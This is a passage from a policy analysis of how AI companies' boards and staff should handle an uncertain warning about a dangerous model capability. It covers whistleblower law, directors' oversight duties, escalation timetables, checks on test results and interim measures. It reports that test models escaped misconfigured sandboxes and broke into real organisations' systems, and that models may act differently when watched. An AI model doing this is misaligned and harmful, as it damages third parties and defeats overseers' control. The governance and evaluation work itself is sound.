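The law has two limits that affect ambiguous warnings. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. The invented evaluator would qualify, but the engineer who runs the test network might not, and a contractor would not. The employee's report must also concern either a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over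 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The hypothetical model could cause $5 billion of damage, but the evaluator puts the probability of danger at only 7.5%. The evaluator can use the anonymous channel if they honestly believe the danger is specific and substantial. They are protected when going to the authorities only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, and a court might not accept one test with a faulty machine as reasonable cause. A company can remove this doubt by promising in writing to protect every good-faith report, however uncertain.

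Federal protection has larger gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither law necessarily protects an evaluator who reports a dangerous AI capability, because the report may not involve fraud or a breach of securities law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law has been broken.

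In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, as well as people who turn out to be wrong but had reasonable grounds for their report. It applies only to breaches of law, not to danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignored a credible warning might well be in breach.

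None of these timetables is fast enough for a release three weeks away. A company could fully comply with SB 53 and still not tell its directors about the evaluator's report until two months after the model went on sale.

### What directors owe under Delaware law

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are registered in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. These lawsuits are known as Caremark claims, after a 1996 case in which the judge called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks or by having one and consciously ignoring its reports.

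*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a missing reporting system. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

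In the *Clovis* case, decided the same year, the directors did have a reporting system. Clovis Oncology was developing a cancer drug, and the rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count only confirmed responses to treatment. Shareholders alleged that the board did nothing after seeing reports showing that managers were also counting unconfirmed ones. A Delaware court allowed this claim to proceed too. Both decisions came before any court trial, so they establish what shareholders have to allege, and neither found the directors liable.

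For an AI developer, the safety of its models probably counts as "mission critical". If the invented company's directors had no way of hearing from the safety team, they would resemble Blue Bell's board. If they received the evaluator's form and never discussed it, they would be closer to Clovis's directors. But if they questioned the evaluator, considered the 7.5%, decided to release and turned out to be wrong, they would almost certainly not be liable, because the law penalises indifference much more than poor judgement.

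Courts have also been reluctant to apply Caremark to ordinary business risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because failing to foresee a bad investment is different from ignoring illegal conduct. Releasing a dangerous model used to be closer to a bad investment than to illegal conduct. SB 53 has changed this to some extent by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The maximum fine is a fiftieth of what a two-week hold would cost the invented company. It may matter mainly because it turns a broken safety promise into a breach of law, which can support a Caremark claim.

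Executives have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must also watch for red flags within their area and report them upwards. An executive who deliberately hid the evaluator's report from the board could therefore be personally liable, although the plaintiff would again have to show bad faith.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. Directors can therefore legally justify an expensive delay, but the public has very little power to demand one, because only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. The 2025 commitments set a stricter duty for OpenAI's directors, who may consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. If they do not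 comply, the attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, can act. The campaign group Not For Private Gain regrets that this duty does not clearly extend to other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

A stock-market listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue. In a listed public benefit corporation, they can sue over how the board balances their interests against the public benefit if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Investors can also claim that the company misled them about its safety testing. American listed companies must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns to a committee of the board, and a company could open the same channel to concerns about dangerous capabilities. However, a listed company's share price can fall when it postpones a product. Anthropic was preparing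 to list in September 2026, while Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

Caremark lawsuits usually come after the harm. Any damages compensate the company for its own losses and don't help a hospital or power grid that an attacker has shut down. The law gives a board good reason to build a reporting system but lets the board decide how fast that system should be.

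### An escalation rule

The rule below is a proposal, and no study has tested the times in it. They come from working backwards in the running example, where the release is three weeks away and stronger safeguards could take two weeks to build, so the company needs a decision within one week.

The rule applies to any report with an estimated probability of danger above the lowest action threshold (2% for the invented company) or a rating of "possible, odds unknown". The company cannot release the model until someone with authority closes the case.

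| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Evaluator | Files the one-page form. The board committee's secretary receives a copy automatically. |
| Tuesday morning | Head of safety | Confirms receipt and adds comments, but cannot edit or withdraw the form. |
| Wednesday evening | Executive in charge of the release | Decides whether to hold it and gives reasons in writing. |
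| Thursday morning | Chair of the board committee | Takes over the case if the executive has refused a hold or has not answered. |
| Friday evening | Board committee | Hears the evaluator and the engineer who disagrees, then decides and records why. |

If the executive orders the hold, the committee reads about it in a weekly summary and does not need to meet. If the executive refuses or does not respond, the case moves up without the evaluator having to act. The two OpenAI employees would have had to go over the heads of top executives to take their concerns further. Most people will not do that over a result that may be a false alarm, so escalation should be automatic.

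Evaluators, like anyone else at the company, should also be able to bypass managers and go to the committee's chair the same day if a manager has told them to withdraw, delay or soften a report, if the report concerns that manager's conduct, or if the model may already be doing harm. If the chair does not respond within a day, they can go to the other independent directors and the external auditor. For a year after a report, the company should need the committee's consent to dismiss or demote the person who made it.

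The rule should name posts rather than teams, because teams can be disbanded. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, an evaluator with an urgent result should not have to work out who now handles it.

If an evaluator filed a report the day before a release, the default rule could delay the release by five days, which would cost the invented company about $18 million at its assumed rate. Staff who oppose a release for other reasons could use the rule to delay it. The company can limit the problem by finishing its main tests at least two weeks before any release, and the committee can close a weak case in an afternoon.

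### Too little expertise and too many warnings

Executives may object that directors don't understand the tests and would receive too many reports. In the earlier invented example, 100 tests a year produce about 11 positive results, or roughly one a month. If executives ordered a hold in half of these cases, the committee would decide only five or six a year. With the lower reporting threshold, which catches 95% of dangerous models, the committee would receive about 32 reports a year and decide about 16 cases.

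A large developer runs far more than 100 tests, and its staff also have worries that do not come from tests, so the committee could receive too many reports. Its secretary could combine those that share a cause, such as the same faulty machine. If too many remain, the committee should openly raise the reporting threshold and accept that it will miss more real dangers. It should not let executives choose which warnings it sees, since they have promised the release date.

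The complaint about expertise is partly right. Directors work part-time, and few could tell from the log of a network attack what the faulty machine contributed. OpenAI has appointed some who probably could. Kolter heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The OpenAI Foundation says Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is joining the committee. Other boards could hire a technical adviser who reports to them rather than to the executives, or use the external auditor that the accord requires.

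A board also needs more than technical knowledge. In 2023 OpenAI's board included Sutskever, one of the best-known AI researchers. He later said that the process of removing Altman had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Directors who can't repeat a test themselves can still ask whether the evaluator reported every run, or why an executive is sure that a fault explains the result.

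A more serious worry is that a committee with the right powers will never use them. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that his committee can request delays until certain safeguards are in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a careful committee from a passive one. A company could publish how many warnings its committee received each year, how many releases the committee delayed and how often it overruled the executives, without revealing anything about the models.

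## How to check a reported capability in the first days

Under the escalation rule, the invented company has from Monday morning to Friday evening to decide whether to hold the release. The safety team can learn a lot about the evaluator's result in that time if it runs the quick checks first and keeps the evidence needed for the slower ones.

A model can pass a test without having the ability (a false positive) because it had seen the answers, got lucky or received help that nobody noticed. It can also fail despite having the ability (a false negative), often because the testers didn't do enough to draw the ability out. Models may behave differently, too, when a prompt looks like a test.

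False positives and false negatives need different checks. Repairing the faulty machine can expose a false positive, but a model that then fails might still have succeeded with better tools. Giving it those tools can expose a false negative, but its success may then be due to the tools rather than the model. A company that wants to release on time will be tempted to run only the checks that could count against the warning, so the team should schedule both kinds before it has any results.

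### The order of the checks

The times below are estimates for the invented company, based partly on how long real tests took in 2026.

| Check | Time | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Save the logs, the exact model version and the network's settings | 2 hours | Nothing by itself, but the later checks depend on it |
| Look for set-up errors and leaked answers | 1 day | That the fault or a known answer explains the success |
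| Repeat the test on the repaired network | 1–2 days | A lucky run, or help from the fault |
| Vary the task | 1–2 days, alongside the repeat | An ability limited to this one network |
| Raise elicitation | 2–3 days | That the model failed only for lack of time or tools |
| Have a second team repeat the test without knowing the first result | 2–3 days | The first team's mistakes and unintended hints |
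| Ask an outside tester | 1–2 weeks | Errors and interests that the whole company shares |

Saving the evidence comes first because an engineer who finds a misconfigured machine will want to fix it, and it is much harder to work out what the fault allowed once the old settings are gone. The team also needs the exact version of the model, since a later one may perform differently, as happened with Mythos Preview.

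Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how quickly a search of old logs can uncover past incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the logs of its own cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, among 141,006 runs, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before anyone looked for it.

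On the first day, an engineer in the running example can trace the model's route through the network, then run an older model overnight on a copy of the unrepaired network. If both models got in through the faulty machine, the fault is the likely explanation.

Leaked answers leave other traces, such as a model entering a password it has not yet found. Answers can also leak during the test, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions (Willison, 2026).

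Even when investigators find a set-up error, it may explain only part of what the model did. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's further analysis had contradicted that explanation by September. The misconfiguration was real, but it did not fully account for what the models had done. The engineer who blames the faulty machine could also be mistaking part of the cause for all of it.

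Before repeating the test, the team should confirm that the network has no open route to the internet and agree how many successes will count as a positive result. It should then run the test several times at once, because a model that succeeds three times in ten will fail three runs in a row about a third of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

Varying the task helps show how far the ability extends. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its test suites. On one, CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. One broken test could hardly explain an improvement on all three. To vary the task, the invented company could rearrange its network, replace the software on some machines, or make the model start without a stolen password.

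### Raising elicitation

The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos scored 80. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with additional software, and the result undercut the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Anyone relying on the first score would have underestimated what an attacker with the same software could do.

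Testers can also let the model work for longer, ask experts to improve the instructions, or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. More time can matter a great deal. Mythos Preview did better on the UK institute's simulated networks as testers raised its budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), up to the largest budget tested.

Companies' published frameworks differ widely in how well they justify their elicitation methods. When Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on this, OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. Seven companies scored 10% or below on whether they consider how extra training or new tools could later make a model more capable.

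The team can always try another tool, so it needs a limit. A sensible limit is the time, money and skill that a serious attacker could bring. The team should also record all the help it gives the model, because an expert who hints at the next step may make the model seem to have a capability it lacks.

Testers should give the older model the same aids as the new one. If the older model also succeeds, the new model is not the source of the danger. The situation is worse if the older model is already on sale, because customers may already have access to the capability.

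### The December 2026 network test

The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, like the invented evaluator's, involved both a surprising success and a misconfiguration. The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

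Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no planted attack path. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was meant to show whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on its own.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
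| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines referred to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

Thesis9 describes the conditions that favoured the models. The misconfiguration gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly like an attacker who has a foothold inside the company. Their cyber safeguards were off, and they faced automated security controls but no security team. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

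All 23 successful runs had these advantages, so even with repetition the test doesn't show that either model could break in from outside, avoid detection or cause damage on a defended network.

The institute could still conclude that cyber capability had advanced, since luck cannot plausibly explain 23 successes in 23 completed runs. The extra access did not include a login or a ready-made route, so the models still had to find their own way through the network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also support this conclusion, because if it had the same extra access, as Thesis9's account suggests, that access was not enough by itself. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it appears in the table.

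The institute also says that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. This is more debatable, since an attack that starts from a foothold leaves out the break-in. But OpenAI had other evidence for the rating, and the institute regards its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. In the next version of the network, it plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

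The evaluator in the invented example could draw a similarly limited conclusion. Suppose the model succeeds repeatedly when given the access that the faulty machine provided, and older models with the same access do not. The model can then probably attack a network after someone else has broken in. That could justify stronger safeguards, even if the model never breaks in from outside.

### What makes testers independent

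A second tester adds much less if the same mistake would mislead both. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (August 2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the same firm, Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. One supplier's error affected three rival companies with their own safety staff, and an error that inflated scores could spread in the same way. This is also a reason for someone other than Irregular to confirm its three sets of results on Astra.

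Testers may share a set-up even when they work for different organisations. TechInformed describes how several agencies jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 on one simulated network. Involving more agencies can mean that more people check the analysis, but a flaw in that network would affect all their conclusions.

A shared supplier is harder to spot. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made attack scenarios, and the firm also helps build the UK institute's networks. If a developer bought one of these scenarios and then asked the institute for a second opinion, both tests might have the same design flaw. There is no sign that this has happened, but a board should ask who built each network.

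A second team inside the company can catch the first team's mistakes, but both teams may have a stake in the answer, such as shares that would gain from a release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends separating the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it. The proposal is for a government-run project, but a company could adopt it by keeping its second team out of the product division.

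The second team should build its own network from the written design, because a copy would include any fault that the first team overlooked. It should receive the new model and an older one under code names, without knowing which is which or what the first team found. Otherwise it may keep trying until it succeeds if it expects success, or give up early if it expects failure. If everyone at the company has already heard the result, the outside tester matters more.

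Outside testers may not be independent either, because the developer may pay them and usually decides what they see. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits the developer to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on having outsiders repeat their tests, but even they treat these repeats as optional.

### Who can test quickly and in secret

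The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it on 17 November, and published the results on 1 December. A government tester can complete a dozen runs in four days and keep the results private until after a release. The institute could work this fast because the network it used for the tests already existed.

Private firms, including Irregular and Gray Swan, also test unreleased models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, was discussing a review of Anthropic's July incidents in which it would receive every transcript and be able to query the models involved.

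The invented company's outside tester would need similar access:

- the exact saved version of the model, with its cyber safeguards off
- enough computing capacity to run many attempts at once
- all the logs from the first test, including failed runs and the model's written reasoning
- the original network settings, opened only after the tester has finished its own runs

Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would take about $2,000 in computing, compared with $50 million for the two-week hold. Contracts are more likely than cost to delay the check. The company should agree with the tester on confidentiality, secure access and fees before it has a warning to check. The contract should let the tester report directly to the board committee. It should also require proof that the test network is sealed, because the tester will be running a possibly dangerous model without its usual safeguards.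 Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor.

### When to stop checking

Executives who want to release the model, or an evaluator who wants to delay it, can ask for another test whenever a result goes against them. To prevent this, on Monday the committee's chair should write down when the committee will decide and how it will respond to each possible result.

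The date for the invented company is Friday evening. The table uses the same assumed error rates as before and treats each team's set of runs as a single test, because runs on the same network share its faults.

| Results by Friday evening | Probability of danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams' repeats fail | 0.4% | Release on schedule |
| One fails, the other is unfinished | 1.8% | Hold until the second result |
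| Neither is finished | 7.5% | Hold |
| One succeeds, the other fails | 13% | Hold and start on stronger safeguards |
| One succeeds, the other is unfinished | 39% | Hold and start on stronger safeguards |
| Both succeed | 84% | Hold and treat the ability as real |

A single failed repeat is not enough to clear the model, because 1.8% is too close to the 2% threshold. A failure should count only if the team has already tried harder to elicit the capability. Even two successful repeats would not justify cancelling the model rather than holding it.

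Under this rule, an unfinished check never counts in favour of release. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes formal checkpoints where developers must make a positive case for safety before they continue. In August 2026, OpenAI likewise expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls before it finished assessing Astra.

A useful result might arrive the Monday after a fixed deadline. The committee could allow an extension if someone can name a result that would change its decision and the day it will arrive, with any interim measures staying in force until then. Many requests would not meet this condition. For example, if the two repeats had disagreed and one outside tester then failed to reproduce the capability, the probability of danger would fall from 13% to about 3%, which is still above the threshold for a hold. The committee could lift the hold only if two outside testers with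 separate networks both reported failures, so the engineers should start on the safeguards without waiting for either.

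## What a board can order before the facts are settled

A board that is waiting for test results can order interim measures instead of releasing or cancelling the model. These are limited, reversible steps that reduce the danger while the company checks the warning. The table lists seven measures, roughly from least to most expensive. The last, deletion, is not an interim measure because it is irreversible.

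| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | How to reverse it | Which warning it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who may use the model | Misuse or leaks by people who don't need it | Some staff and early customers lose access | Restore their accounts | Any warning, from the first hour |
| Tighten security of the weights | Theft of the model | Engineers' time and slower research | Relax the controls | An ability that a thief could use |
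| Limit internal use | Harm the model does by itself during tests or office work | Slower work, plus the cost of monitoring | Restore tools and network access task by task | Signs that the model can break into systems or ignores limits |
| Delay release | Misuse by customers | Lost sales | Set a new date | A danger that better safeguards could reduce |
| Release to selected defenders only | Misuse by the public while defenders fix flaws | Most of the model's sales | Widen access in stages | A well-supported warning about an ability that defenders can also use |
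| Pause training | Harm during training, and a still stronger model | Idle staff and computers, and lost ground to rivals | Restart from the last saved version | Misbehaviour in training, or safeguards that don't work |
| Delete the model | Any later use or theft of the deleted copies | The whole investment | Train it again | Near-certain, extreme danger that the company cannot contain |

The order can vary by case. For example, a week's pause in training may cost much less than a year of selling only to defenders.

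A company can restrict users by changing permissions, but securing the weights takes preparation and could not all be done in the week after a warning. Anyone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards. Anthropic protected the weights of its model Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because weights are very large files, this limit gives the security team time to notice and block a theft.

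A company can limit internal use by restricting what the model may do as well as who may run it. After its finding about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It also monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The people who want to continue have to prove their case, unlike at Morton Thiokol in 1986. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

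A pause in training can be selective. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Its largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments in September.

Deleting the model is a poor response to an ambiguous warning because it destroys the evidence, and nobody could then repeat the evaluator's test. It also leaves any stolen copy untouched, and the staff still know how to build another. A board that fears the model could instead have the weights encrypted and stored offline, with the key split between several people.

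### What a delay leaves exposed

Delaying a release keeps the model away from customers but does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the internal test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models were running without the usual safety monitoring when they broke into three companies. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he did not name one.

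Delaying a release can even increase the internal risk, because staff may spend longer working with a model that has no release date. Employees at Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced that it would not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. The review did not catch some problems in Anthropic's own safety processes, which the company discovered only after staff had been using the model. OpenAI now also requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it applied this check to Astra.

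A board that orders a delay should therefore decide at the same meeting who may keep using the model, and for what.

### Four decisions without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but could not rule it out because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests. Besides securing the weights, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had begun preparing these protections before it knew which model would need them, so they were ready at launch.

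Nine months later the question was still open. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The company did learn that it could afford the protections.

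OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classes it as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But it did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. Outside experts thought the agent could save trained people days of research, but that its errors could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

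OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements, each of which looked minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. NASA's engineers had not added up the damage to the shuttle's seals in this way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and sending some for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met its own security standard. When it later released GPT-5, OpenAI repeated its wording about definitive evidence, so that release did not settle the matter either.

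The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger. In Anthropic's tests, it independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It was still unclear how much harm a general release would do. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had similar models. Anthropic later released another model in two forms. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant safeguards for a few trusted partners. The restriction on Mythos Preview thus gave Anthropic time to develop a safer way of selling such a model.

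OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while its evidence about the model was still preliminary. The expert-led tests that helped confirm the Critical rating were more convincing, because Astra escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. When OpenAI released the model, it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

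None of the four warnings has turned out to be a false alarm, but two were never resolved, and companies have more reason to publicise their precautions than the warnings they ignored. Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent both went on sale with extra protections, which is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping a finished model off the market. The companies did hold something back with Mythos Preview and Astra, where the evidence was stronger.

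### Fixed rules or judgement at the time

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set fixed rules for which safeguards the company had to have once a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Such a rule is useful when a release date is close, because executives cannot easily reopen the question of whether safeguards matter. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards.

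Fixed rules can miss unforeseen dangers. Anthropic used its own judgement to restrict Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model, and says that its policy did not require it to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has no threshold for cyberattack, though it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Other developers are no better prepared for surprises. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, most companies got close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Many of the rules were also loosely worded, with phrases such as "may consider" used even for steps as serious as a pause.

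A company can also rewrite its rules. Anthropic's version history (2026) and the July update show nine versions in less than three years. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. In February 2026 it made a much larger change, replacing its promise to pause with plans for itself, recommendations for the industry and public goals that it says are not hard commitments. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it remains free to pause in other cases.

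Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Both could be true, since the old rule may have been unrealistic, but a rule that a company drops before it becomes expensive offers little protection against commercial pressure. Anthropic at least publishes its changes and reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments elsewhere had weakened without a clear justification.

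The July policy also changes the board's role. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide in most cases. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already just as risky. The board must also approve changes to the policy.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI began rewriting it once models approached its upper thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should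 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That would require a decision long before release.

Relying on judgement alone would be worse, because judgement is easier to distort than a test score, and Anthropic admits that its assessments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective judgement. A reasonable compromise is to fix the minimum response in advance and let people use their judgement only to add to it. Anthropic's policy allowed this in 2025, when the company gave Opus 4 more protection than it was sure the model needed. For unforeseen dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause, and that staff be required to report an ability well before it is serious enough to need one.

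A board could also decide that a weakened version of a rule will never apply to a model already under a warning. The board could still repeal that decision, but it would have to do so openly, before the case was resolved.

### The case against acting early

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that competitors may carry on while one company waits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI as saying that its own pause in training and evaluation set it back against competitors. This objection is serious for a long pause in training but much weaker for measures such as restricting access or securing the weights, which barely affect the release date. A two-week delay falls in between, and a company can limit the loss by building safeguards during that time. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless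 ones overtake them, has not yet arisen.

Early restrictions can also harm defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix flaws. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to security. Releasing the model to selected defenders reduces this problem, but the company is likely to leave out people such as a small hospital's only security engineer, who are harder to identify and vet than large software firms. Early access also helps little if the selected defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them. A board that orders a restricted release should ask these defenders what they have fixed, and widen access as the safeguards improve.

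The third objection is that temporary limits become permanent. The ASL-3 protections began as a precaution for one model, and Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve them. Keeping them may be right, since later models are more capable and the burden has proved reasonable. But nobody had to decide whether the original precaution was necessary. Anthropic had said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding, and the available tests could not show whether the model was below the threshold.

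### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a measure

To avoid this, each order should have an expiry date and name a result that would end it sooner. The result must be attainable, so "until two teams have failed to reproduce the attack on separate networks" is a better condition than "until the model is safe." OpenAI's conditions in August were attainable, because each paused research task could resume once it met the new security requirements.

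The order should also specify what happens if the committee hasn't made a decision by the expiry date. Automatic expiry could let executives escape the measure by postponing a meeting, while automatic renewal could keep it in place for years without anyone defending it. A sensible default is to extend the measure once, for a week, and send the question to the full board, which must then vote to renew it or lift it.

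Even when a measure has an expiry date, board members may renew it out of habit. Requiring new written reasons for each renewal makes this harder, especially if the committee must state what it has learned since the last vote. If it has learned nothing and has no further test planned, it should either lift the measure or replace it with one it is prepared to keep.

### Three weeks of decisions

Suppose the release in the running example is planned for the Monday after week 3. The timetable shows one possible sequence of results, assuming the same error rates as before.

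| Day | What the company knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, week 1 | One success on a network with a faulty machine (7.5%) | The head of safety limits the model to people checking the warning, cuts its internet access and requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. The limits expire on Friday. |
| Wednesday, week 1 | No new results | The executive in charge refuses to hold the release, so the case goes to the board committee. |
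| Friday, week 1 | The first team's repeat succeeds on a repaired network, and the second team has not finished (39%) | The committee orders a hold, renews the internal limits and tells engineers to start on stronger safeguards. Both orders expire on Friday of week 3. |
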